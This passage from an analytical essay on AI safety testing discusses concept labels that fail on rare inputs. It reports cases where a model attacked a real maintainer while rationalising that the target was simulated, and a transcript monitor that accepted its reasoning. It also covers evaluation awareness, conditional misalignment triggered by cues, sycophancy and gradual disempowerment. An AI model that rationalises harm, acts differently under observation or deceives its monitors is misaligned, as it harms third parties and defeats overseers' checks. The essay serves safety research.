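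This is the strongest evidence from these incidents for a failure of motive. The model had the information and used it correctly when asked, but it made no difference to the attack. However, a question about harm is a different input from a long hacking task, because the question brings up the possibility of harm. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the runs that continued the attack contained no reasoning about harm to real people. Mythos 5 may not have registered that the maintainer was real until somebody asked. Järviniemi and colleagues think its alignment training may work less well on long, difficult tasks than on direct questions. If so, a label such as "harms a real person" could show almost perfect agreement when a developer checks it on questions and answers, and still fail during an attack.

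Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the repository contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such files. Others were circular, such as reasoning that the exercise must have a solution and attacking the maintainer was the only route left, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. If the model had been honestly confused, it should sometimes have made bad arguments that the maintainer was real. A lack of ability does not explain the arguments either, because Mythos 5 made them more often than less capable Claude models did.

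### What the models' internals revealed

Reliably reading the model's internal activity could in principle distinguish between the explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues relied on behaviour, written reasoning and answers to questions, and they point out that the last two come from the model being investigated and are hard to verify. Anthropic did examine internal activity, using two tools that relate activations to words. A natural language autoencoder writes a paragraph describing what an activation represents. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word.

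Mythos 5 took 234 actions while calling its surroundings simulated. For 44 of them, or 19%, the autoencoder's description indicated that something was real, though nothing in the nearby text did. The template lens found words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences. Both results hint that the model internally represented more doubt than it wrote down.

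Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. The autoencoder's output is sometimes fabricated, and some of it has an innocent explanation. It described the model as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the output may have only described that text. The same problem arose in the training of Mythos Preview, where features for deception fired when the model was only reading about deception.

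To check whether the tools were right about this run, researchers would need another way to find out what the model had registered, which is what the tools were for. The words the tools produce are concept labels, and nobody could check them on the input that mattered.

Anthropic also tested which of its monitors would have caught the attacks. One monitor, a language model that reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers gave it only the actions, it flagged about 50%. The company's classifiers for cyberattacks each flagged more than 40% of turns in all three of the transcripts that Anthropic studied closely. They flag hacking whether or not the target is real, so claims about a simulation did not affect them. But they also flag the hacking that an exercise is meant to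 test, so testers switch them off.

### When the model recognises the test

In these incidents, models treated real situations as tests. The reverse problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that it is in a test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend rather than how capable it is.

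In a test, a model that thinks its surroundings are fake may attack more freely than it would in reality, because nobody would get hurt, while a model that suspects it is being judged may attack less. Järviniemi and colleagues encountered both kinds of suspicion in a larger experiment that put eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party.

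Mythos 5 tried to attack in 60% of runs, and wrote in only 2% of them that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Newer Claude models raised that possibility much more often and attacked much less often, in 1% of runs for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and none for Opus 5.5. This may be because they have better motives or because they are better at noticing when they are being tested. GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% it correctly stated that the outputs it was getting were fabricated, so its result is also hard to interpret.

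XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) points out that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic gives some of the credit to training, while the institute's researchers say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. Anthropic compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had practised more tasks in which the right response is to accept failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other version about 2.8. These scores also come from simulated scenarios, so awareness of being tested could have affected them.

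A short calculation shows how much awareness could hide. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, and let h₁ and h₀ be the rates of harmful behaviour with and without that suspicion. The measured rate is

h = a · h₁ + (1 − a) · h₀

Suppose a is 0.96 and the model never attacks when it suspects a test. If it attacked in 60% of the remaining runs, as Mythos 5 did overall, the measured attack rate would be only 0.04 × 0.6 = 2.4%. Even a result with no attacks would not be very reassuring, because only about 12 of 300 runs would be free of suspicion, and 12 runs without an attack are compatible with an attack rate of up to about 22%.

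This is close to the worst case. A model that considers the possibility of a test has not necessarily concluded that it is in one, and may not behave any differently. A test would also remain informative if the model suspected tests just as often in real use, because the same suspicion would then restrain it there. Tests become less informative when the model suspects them more often during testing than in real use. Information about real use is scarce, but OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic for one model (cited by Järviniemi and colleagues). That is a different kind of suspicion in a different company's model, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how large the difference between testing and real use might be.

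Testers can copy a dangerous situation in every visible detail, but they leave out the real opportunity to do harm because including it would be unsafe. The model's behaviour is good evidence of what it would do in reality if it does not notice this omission. But if it notices, the test measures what it does when an attack would gain it nothing and might count against it, so a model with bad motives could behave the same as one with good motives.

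Developers can check a concept label such as "planning to escape" only on safe inputs. If the model recognises every staged escape as fake, these checks cannot show whether the labelled feature would respond to a real one.

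## The reply that ordinary inputs matter more

One reply to the argument about rare inputs is that everyday uses deserve most of the attention. People mostly want help with code, letters and decisions, and very few conversations give an AI system a chance to escape or attack anyone. Small harms in everyday use can add up, and the same fault may occur thousands of times a day. Everyday use also shapes a model's usual behavior and gives people the chance to correct it.

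### Harm that builds up in small steps

Christiano thinks things could go badly wrong even in a low-stakes setting. If safeguards made every big change slow, the situation could still "deteriorate in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understood. An alarm triggered only by a catastrophe would not go off during this decline.

Christiano had already described how this might happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can use AI to try many messages and keep the ones that work. The same method can't help Bob decide whether electing Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help succeeded. As AI improves, people's ability to reach measurable goals grows much faster than their ability to reach the goals they care about.

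Police forces, for example, might use AI to reduce complaints and make people feel secure. At first the best way to do this is to prevent crime, but as the AI gets better at optimising, it finds other ways, such as hiding information and suppressing complaints. For a while people notice and choose better measures, but eventually choosing them becomes too complicated, and people hand that job to AI systems that again pursue something easy to measure. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because making society look prosperous is one of these easily measured goals.

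In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if AI systems do what their users ask. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. About 60% of US output has gone to paying for labour for more than a century, governments live on taxes, and even a dictator needs soldiers who obey orders. If AI does the work, earns the taxable profits and staffs the security forces, these systems will depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens.

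This can happen without anyone planning it. A company that keeps people in charge of every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and countries face similar pressure from their rivals. Remedies can also backfire. If the state hands out the wealth that AI creates, citizens come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence this way and be unable to regain it.

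This is a problem for the argument about rare inputs, because every concept label could be right on every input and people would still lose control. The formula for expected harm omits this loss, since it includes only harm from divergent inputs. Suppose each task that people hand over to AI reduces their remaining influence by one part in 10,000, which is small enough to ignore when each task is judged by its immediate effect. After 10,000 such tasks they have 37% of their influence left, and after 30,000 they have 5%.

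Both accounts are forecasts that rest more on reasoning and historical comparisons than on measurements. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

Gradual change can do harm of its own, and it may also make failures on rare inputs more damaging. In the second half of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well as long as that is the best way to get it. Once society depends on automation, a war or a serious cyberattack could push some of these systems into circumstances unlike those in their training. Their failures would disrupt other systems, and people might be unable to recover.

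### Small faults in a very large number of conversations

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

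OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It changed the model's instructions that Sunday and began restoring the old version on Monday.

A thumbs-up works much like a concept label for "good answer", and this one failed on flattery, a very ordinary input.

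Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to rate how far each of 1.5 million conversations with Claude could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, the potential to distort beliefs was severe, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. That is about one conversation in 1,300, but at that rate a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief.

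Milder flattery is more common. According to Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), about 6% of conversations with Claude ask for personal guidance, and Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those. That is about 0.54% of all conversations, or 540,000 a day for a service of the same size. Other companies' models flatter users too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned manipulating or deceiving someone.

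With some invented costs, the break-even ratio shows how ordinary inputs can come out ahead. Suppose a label for sycophancy fails on 0.5% of ordinary conversations, and each failure costs the user $1 on average through slightly worse decisions. One conversation in a million is novel, and the label fails on 30% of those. The ratio is then

1,000,000 × (0.005 / 0.3) ≈ 16,700

Failures on novel inputs cost more in total than ordinary failures only if each one costs more than about $16,700. At $10,000 each, the 30 novel failures in a day of 100 million conversations cost $300,000, while the 500,000 ordinary failures cost $500,000.

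Over ten years, that lead adds up to $730 million, so one catastrophe costing more than that would reverse the result, as would a 1% chance of one costing more than $73 billion. The greater volume of ordinary inputs therefore makes them matter more only if there is some limit to how much damage a novel failure can do.

Much of the harm from ordinary flattery may also fall on a small group of people, which the average of $1 doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and the potential for distortion was higher when users were vulnerable. Random tests can still find these cases, since 1,000 conversations would include about three.

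### How narrow training spreads

Everyday inputs would matter even if everyday harm were trivial, because they shape what a model does in rare situations. Most of the evidence about how a model would behave in a catastrophe also comes from ordinary use, much as Carlsmith's trust in Bob is based on Bob's ordinary life.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known experiment on this, by Betley and colleagues. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) using only computer programs with security flaws. Afterwards, when people asked it about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and have since produced it by training models on bad advice and on tasks where a model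 can cheat.

Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data and 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that a model trained on insecure code would not be penalised for writing more of it. For 12 of the 13 sets, they also trained a second copy on the same prompts with good answers. These copies showed almost no increase in bad behaviour, so the bad answers, rather than the subject or the extra training, must have caused the increase in the first copies.

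Good behaviour may spread in the same way. Anthropic trained two new models on invented conversations in which people ask for relationship advice and push back against the answer. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the model before it, and both new models also improved on other kinds of personal guidance. Many other things changed between the models, so Anthropic does not claim this training caused the improvement.

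In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of misalignment varied between test questions. They could partly predict a model's score on a question from its activations on that question before the narrow training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, mainly at the largest sizes.

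Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a bad "persona" the model already contains, while others point to the intentions the data imply or to the training process itself. Domingues and colleagues add that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. It is therefore hard to tell from a single misalignment score which rare situations would be dangerous.

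A more serious problem with using ordinary behaviour as evidence is that a model can behave well on ordinary inputs and still be misaligned on others. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of the insecure programs and good answers to ordinary requests, as might happen if a few bad examples slipped into a developer's data. On the usual test questions, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 22.3% for a model trained on 20% insecure code and to 25.0% for one trained on 90%.

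They got a similar result with recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. When poisonous recipes made up 20% of the training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a question about how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. In the experiments with code, training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour afterwards did not remove the misalignment either.

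These setups are artificial, and a developer who knew about the bad data could test for cues like these. Diluting the bad data also lowered the rate of misaligned answers, even when the cue was present. But a developer who didn't know about the bad data would see a well-behaved model. If the cue for Python code appeared in one conversation in 1,000, a rate of 22.3% would mean one misaligned answer in about 4,500 conversations. A random test of 1,000 conversations would find no misaligned answers 80% of the time, while a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 22,000 of them daily.

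Narrow training can affect behaviour far outside its subject, which is a good reason to care about what ordinary training teaches. But a model's ordinary behaviour is much weaker evidence of what it has learned. The cue can also be something common, since many people ask for Python code or go fishing.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think AI safety will come mainly from how people deploy it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These changed the world greatly but slowly, because people had to build products and reorganise their work around them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they add that AI does good or harm when people deploy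 it, which gives institutions many chances to step in.

On this view, nobody gives a system important decisions until it has proved reliable on less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it takes the order too literally, it ignores traffic laws or steals, and its owners shut it down long before anyone trusts it with more. The market can also reward safety. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo had the best safety results and did well commercially, while Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind.

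They also want the main defences to be outside the model. When someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the request often doesn't reveal whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, and no probe can recover information from the activations that the model never had. An email filter or a secure browser can still stop the fraud, and similar defences would limit the damage from a misaligned AI. In the formula, these defences lower the stakes of a wrong label without making the label more accurate.

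Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, because nobody yet knows whether the true risk is above zero. They object to calculating expected harm from probabilities that are only personal judgements. The calculations about rare inputs are open to this objection, but having no good estimate of a risk is not evidence that it is small. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes this part of the essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing against putting speculative risks in a separate category and giving them low priority.

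The claim that systems have to earn trust step by step also has a weakness. A good record on minor tasks, much like high tested agreement, supports trust in a bigger task only if that task resembles the earlier ones. The paperclip robot is an easy case because its fault shows up on its first errand. In its checks before release, Anthropic had seen nothing as severe as the attacks that Claude models later made when a hacking exercise turned out to have a live internet connection. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that people found the problem, investigated it and changed their methods, as they do with other technologies, but people could do this because the damage was limited.

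The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not their view of safety. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what dangerous abilities will emerge. Kapoor and Narayanan reply in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that society has coped with something similar before. For years, automatic tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Although anyone could download these tools, they came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

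They concede that the early years of computer worms were painful, that governments have invested too little in defences, and that the transition to AI won't be smooth by default. In their earlier guide, they also say that the whole view is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

### Which faults get repaired

Common faults have one great advantage over rare catastrophes, which is that people can usually see them and fix them. OpenAI had its flattering update in use for about five days. Anthropic measured sycophancy about relationships and roughly halved it in the next model. The total harm from a fault is

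h × τ

where h is the harm it does per day and τ is the number of days until somebody repairs it. In the invented example, ordinary failures cost $500,000 a day. If the developer fixes them in five days they cost $2.5 million in all, and a single novel failure could easily cost more. If nobody ever notices them, they cost $1.8 billion in ten years. No repair is possible after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to make one.

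This asymmetry is a good reason to give rare failures extra weight when they are irreversible, even if ordinary failures do more harm on a typical day. But the asymmetry depends on people noticing ordinary faults.

People often enjoy flattery from a model. Claude's users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. In the experiments on sycophantic AI, which had 1,604 participants, people rated the flattering answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again, although the flattery made them less inclined to be considerate towards others. A developer who retrained the model on such ratings would make the flattery worse. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that scores answers and whose training had rewarded helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with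 more potential for distortion.

OpenAI probably caught its mistake because the change was sudden. If the model had become slightly more flattering with each update, users might have liked every new version a little better than the last. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with a potential for distortion became more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. They don't know why, and the increase may only reflect a change in who was sending feedback.

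Even when people notice a harm, they may not be able to trace it to its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves give social media as an example of slow correction. After a transport accident, it is fairly easy to trace the harm to a faulty product, but researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds do, and regulators have been slow to act. The two authors expect some uses of AI to be more like transport and others more like social media. Personal advice seems closer to social media, and they admit in their guide that some harmful effects of sycophancy surprised most observers.

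A gradual loss of influence would be even harder to detect. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people have no outside standard for judging how well a whole economy or state serves them, and that growing wealth could hide the change. People would also need the influence they had lost to regain it. A slow harm can therefore become as permanent as a sudden one, so a fault's frequency alone does not determine its urgency.

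A wrong label can make a fault look fixed, which delays repair. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are flattering, half of them openly and half subtly, and the label detects only open flattery. Training then cuts open flattery from 10% of answers to 5%, while subtle flattery rises from 10% to 13%. The developer sees the measured rate fall by half, although the true rate has fallen only from 20% to 18%.

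Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic, where researchers checked a small subset of the grades by hand. But it used one version of Claude to detect sycophancy and another copy of Claude to grade answers during training. If both missed the same subtle kind of sycophancy, the published improvement would look just as large.

Quick repair can also have a drawback. Christiano worries that if people deal well with small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one, and so may have no clear warning before a failure they can't recover from.

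### Unfamiliar situations every day

Kinds of input become more or less common over time. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more in 2025 than a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus. These conversations had become common before the company had adequate tests for them.

Some common inputs also have high stakes. Anthropic found that people ask Claude about medication doses, infant care, immigration and debt. Some of them said they used AI because they couldn't find or afford a professional. A wrong answer could do lasting damage to the person who asked.

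Whether an input is unfamiliar also depends on whose experience we consider. The Serbian sentences that Karne's features missed were about everyday subjects and are ordinary to a Serbian speaker.

A conversation can also become unfamiliar gradually. Sharma and colleagues describe users who began with a vague suspicion and, over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, built an elaborate story of surveillance and persecution. Claude confirmed the story at each stage and treated coincidences as proof. Many of the individual messages could have come from an ordinary conversation, so labels applied to one message at a time might be correct for most of them and still fail to detect the gradual change. An assistant that learned to predict people very well would also meet hard cases of manipulation in everyday conversations.

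There may be very many kinds of unusual input, and together they can make up a large share of use. If there are 50,000 kinds and each accounts for one conversation in a million, together they account for 5% of all conversations, or 5 million a day for a service that handles 100 million. A random test of 1,000 conversations would contain about 50 of them, nearly all of different kinds. A tester could use those 50 to roughly estimate how often a label fails on unusual inputs in general, which is what matters if the harm is spread evenly across them. But if most of the danger lies in just one of the 50,000 kinds, the test has only a 0.1% chance of including it.

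## What can be done when a label may not hold

Testing more conversations at random is a slow way to find the danger when most of it lies in one rare kind of input. Developers can still limit what they conclude from a label and prepare for it to be wrong. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but have tried most of them only on small models or simple tasks.

### Stating what the evidence supports

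A 2026 proposal would give every feature or probe an "Evidence Profile", a short record of the evidence behind its label and the strongest claim the evidence justifies.

| Part of the profile | Typical test | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | Count misses and false alarms, or compute the AUROC | The pattern reliably detects the behaviour |
| Causal validation | Suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the behaviour changes | The pattern influences the behaviour |
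| Specificity validation | Try related behaviours and look for counterexamples | The label says what the pattern represents |

The proposal's main example is a pattern that researchers have labelled "malicious cyber planning". It has a high AUROC, and the planning stops when they suppress the pattern and appears when they strengthen it. Then another team finds that the pattern is also active during compiler optimisation, research on software flaws and capture-the-flag exercises, so an alarm based on it would keep going off for honest programmers. The original results still stand, but the pattern may represent something much broader, such as long technical reasoning.

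Researchers could catch a wrong label earlier by listing rival interpretations in advance, such as debugging or malware analysis, and testing which one best explains when the pattern is active. They would also check that suppressing the pattern doesn't simply make the model worse at everything. One sample profile has an AUROC of 0.96 and passes both causal tests, but nobody has compared the rival interpretations, so the evidence is described as strong but incomplete. A developer could then make that comparison or use the signal only alongside others.

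A profile is mostly record-keeping, but it would discourage people from treating causal evidence as evidence of meaning. In the "manipulating the user" example, suppressing the feature would probably reduce flattery and threats whichever reading of the label is correct, so a causal test could not distinguish them.

The proposal has no standard test of specificity and doesn't specify how a profile should cover behaviour unlike anything in the test data. A profile could at least list the kinds of input that researchers tried and how many of each, since an AUROC of 0.96 on short chat messages is weak evidence about a task that takes a month.

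### Noticing an unfamiliar input

If developers could recognise the inputs their tests had missed, they could distrust a label on those inputs without knowing how it fails. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, looked inside a model for signs that an input was unfamiliar. They trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, trained sparse autoencoders on its activations, and gave it stories with errors in a growing share of the words. The number of different features that fired rose almost in proportion to that share, and was nearly 30% higher than for clean text when every word contained an error.

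A sparse autoencoder learns to describe familiar activations with few features. Unfamiliar activations tend to need more features, or the autoencoder rebuilds them badly. The researchers combine the two signs in an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ)

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activation x, divided by the median error s on the training data. The second term gives more weight to rare features, where zᵢ is how strongly feature i fires and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which it fires. With natural logarithms, a feature that fires on half the examples adds nothing, one that fires on 1% adds 4.6 times its strength, and one that fires on 0.01% adds 9.2 times.

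The score doesn't use the features' labels, so a wrong label cannot affect it. It is also available before the model starts to answer. In principle, a developer could use it to flag decisions that a model reaches through unusual internal activity, even when the text looks normal. In the vault thought experiment, a thief's tampering with the camera might show up as such activity inside the predictor, though Suresh and colleagues did not test anything like this.

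Their measurements suggest that small changes are hard to detect. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for stories with errors in half of the words. With errors in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of clean text. Yet errors in only 5% of the words of exam questions lowered the accuracy of the much larger Llama-3.1-8B from 66.7% to 51.0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although its written reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the errors.

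Suresh and colleagues had more success with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks made more features fire than unsuccessful ones. The researchers then trained the model to move its features on successful jailbreaks towards their average on unsuccessful ones. On 1,988 new jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 46% to 7%, and the model's exam results barely changed. The training used about 8,000 prompts from the same collection, so the result covers only attacks of a known kind.

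When novel inputs are rare, even a good detector would produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose it flags 90% of novel inputs and only 1% of ordinary ones. If one input in a million is novel, a service with 100 million inputs a day would get about a million flags, of which 90 would be correct. People could not review them all. The service could instead respond to every flag with a simple precaution, or use the scores to decide which inputs people should label first. The experiments give some support for the second use, because the small model learned to handle typing errors better from high-scoring stories than from the lowest-scoring ones.

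Concept labels can also diverge on an input that looks familiar. When the assistant steers the woman towards selling her mother's house, every sentence is plain, true advice of a kind the model has seen many times. Only the way the assistant chose the sentences is unusual. This can't be detected from the words alone, but the energy score might pick it up if the choice left a trace in the activations.

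### Asking for help or stopping

Plaut argues in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that when an AI notices that a situation is unfamiliar, it should ask for help or fall back on a safe action. Plaut's example is a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty worktop and now finds a vase in the way. The robot cannot tell from its training whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral, because the training is compatible with all three.

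Plaut and colleagues tried this in the platform game whose coin moves after training. At each step, the AI could keep playing or hand over the rest of the level to a mentor that knew the real goal. The aim was to score well with few requests for help. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of a level, whether to ask for help. Plaut suspects that these methods were designed for less subtle changes than moving a small yellow coin.

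In one of the two best methods, the AI asked for help with a fixed probability at every step, without any detection. If that probability is 1%, an AI that finishes a level in 50 steps has a 39% chance of asking, while one that is still stuck after 300 steps has a 95% chance of having asked. The method works because an AI that has run past the coin gets stuck at the wall, where it does no harm. If the wrong goal had been dangerous, the request could have come too late. The other method checked whether the AI's preferred action had a low probability.

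Plaut's team used language models to test stopping instead of asking. They gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks that involved using tools, and another model rated each result for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Telling the models that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. When the instructions also told the models to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences, safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. No prompt urged caution without mentioning quitting, so some of the gain may come from the reminder about safety.

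In the replays of the 2026 hacking incidents, Anthropic's research model always gave up when it had permission to stop and had just learned that its target was gone, which gives this idea some support. Permission to stop would help less with a model like Mythos 5, which kept finding reasons to continue.

Plaut also has two mathematical results about learning when a mistake may be impossible to repair. Trial and error alone cannot work here, because if one of two unfamiliar actions leads to heaven forever and the other to hell, the AI can only find out which is which by taking one, and then it cannot go back.

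In the first result, a mentor can show the AI what to do. Plaut and colleagues proved that both the AI's total shortfall compared with the mentor and the number of times it asks for help can grow more slowly than the number of decisions, T. For example, if requests grew in proportion to √T, the AI might ask 100 times in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 times in its first million, so the rate of asking would fall from 1% to 0.1%.

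In the second result, the AI has no mentor and can either act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Acting on a familiar input earns a positive reward, and the reward cannot fall faster than a fixed rate as inputs become less familiar. If acting on a familiar input earns 1 and the reward falls by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, then acting on any input within a distance of 1 / 0.5 = 2 from it cannot earn less than 0. The AI starts with familiar inputs, explores outwards cautiously, and abstains on inputs that are too far away, although acting on some of them would have been fine.

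Both proofs assume that similar inputs have similar outcomes and that the AI can measure similarity. Two situations that differ only in whether a reviewer is watching look very similar, but one may be far more dangerous. Plaut answers that a suitable measure would put such inputs far apart, just as a doctor might treat a 3 mm spot on an X-ray very differently from a 3.1 mm spot if the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm. But building such a measure requires knowing which differences matter, which is the main difficulty with a concept label.

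Asking for help also works only if the AI is motivated to get the answer. Plaut accepts that a misaligned AI would probably misreport its uncertainty, and intends the approach to be part of training, before an AI develops motives to do this. Stopping can also cause harm, for example if a person asks about a medication dose at night and the AI declines to answer.

### Keeping several readings of a label

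A label that passes its tests may have several readings, and training usually settles on one of them with no indication that it has done so. Armstrong wants to prevent this. *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?* summarises his plan as keeping every extrapolation that fits the training data and then choosing a safe one. The plan is meant to address model splintering.

The first test case used pictures of lions and huskies. All the lions were in the desert and all the huskies were in the snow, so a classifier could get every picture right by looking at either the animal or the background. An AI that follows the plan would learn both classifiers. When it is given a picture of a lion in the snow, the two classifiers give different answers, and the AI can ask a person which one to use.

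An algorithm can find the second classifier by looking for rules that agree on all the labelled pictures but disagree on some unlabelled ones. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong explains that the unlabelled pictures show which features occur separately in the world, so the AI can ignore hundreds of interpretations of the label that never give different answers. Unlabelled inputs are easy to collect, but the method can distinguish two interpretations only once it has a picture on which they disagree.

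Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, recreated an old and probably invented story about a Pentagon tank detector that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. They trained an image classifier on tanks photographed on bright days and forests photographed on dark days. It separated the training pictures perfectly but did badly on new pictures in which tanks and brightness were less closely linked. Their algorithm then used the new pictures to find a second classifier, which did recognise tanks. A person could tell which feature each classifier used from just the two pictures on which the classifiers disagreed most.

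The demonstration is encouraging, but Leask and colleagues give no error rates or technical details, and tanks are easy to recognise. Different interpretations of "manipulation" would be much harder to compare. A reader of one of Armstrong's explanations raises a similar problem. An advanced AI may find that two very abstract concepts diverge, and it can't show people a picture of either. If the AI has to work out how to ask the question, people are again relying on its good intentions.

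When nobody can answer, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture of the candidates. Suppose an AI trained on videos of happy people could be aiming for happy people (R₁) or for videos of happy people (R₂). It could maximise

R = log R₁ + log R₂

which is the same as maximising the product R₁ × R₂. A plan that scores 0.001 on people and 1,000,000 on videos has a product of 1,000, while a plan that scores 1,000 on each has a product of 1,000,000, so the AI chooses the second. But if it could make enough videos to score a trillion, the first kind of plan would win again, with a product of a billion. The mixture therefore protects people only if no candidate can grow large enough to make up for the others.

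A cautious alarm goes off if any candidate reading fires, which adds false alarms. If each reading independently gives a false alarm on 1% of inputs, two readings together give one on about 2% of inputs, and 100 readings give one on about 63%.

The right reading also has to be on the list. Armstrong has not proved that it usually would be, but strongly believes so, because "happy people" fits videos of happy people far better than an unrelated reading such as "the movements of Jupiter's moons" does.

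More recent results are less encouraging. In a 2026 test, Anthropic took solutions to school mathematics problems and added a distracting feature unrelated to correctness, such as sycophancy or unusual punctuation. Methods for picking out the correct solutions did worse when the distraction was conspicuous. Combining the scores of several probes helped only sometimes. This is only indirect evidence about Armstrong's plan, because a weighted sum blends the readings, while Armstrong would keep them separate and ask which one is intended. Armstrong's own demonstrations have mostly involved images with two readings that a person can tell apart at a glance.

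### Rehearsing the dangerous step

Developers have to trust an AI on dangerous inputs after testing it only on safe ones. They can at least practise extending that trust from one set of safe inputs to another. Carlsmith illustrates this with American football fans in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

An AI has access to a button that would give it more computing power, which would help it do most tasks better. Developers train it not to press the button, but never let it talk to Miami Dolphins fans during training. To predict whether it will leave the button alone when it first meets one, they also keep fans of the Jets, the Patriots and the Bills out of the training. They then introduce each of these groups in turn and check whether the AI presses the button the first time. If it doesn't, there is little reason to expect it to press the button when it meets a Dolphins fan.

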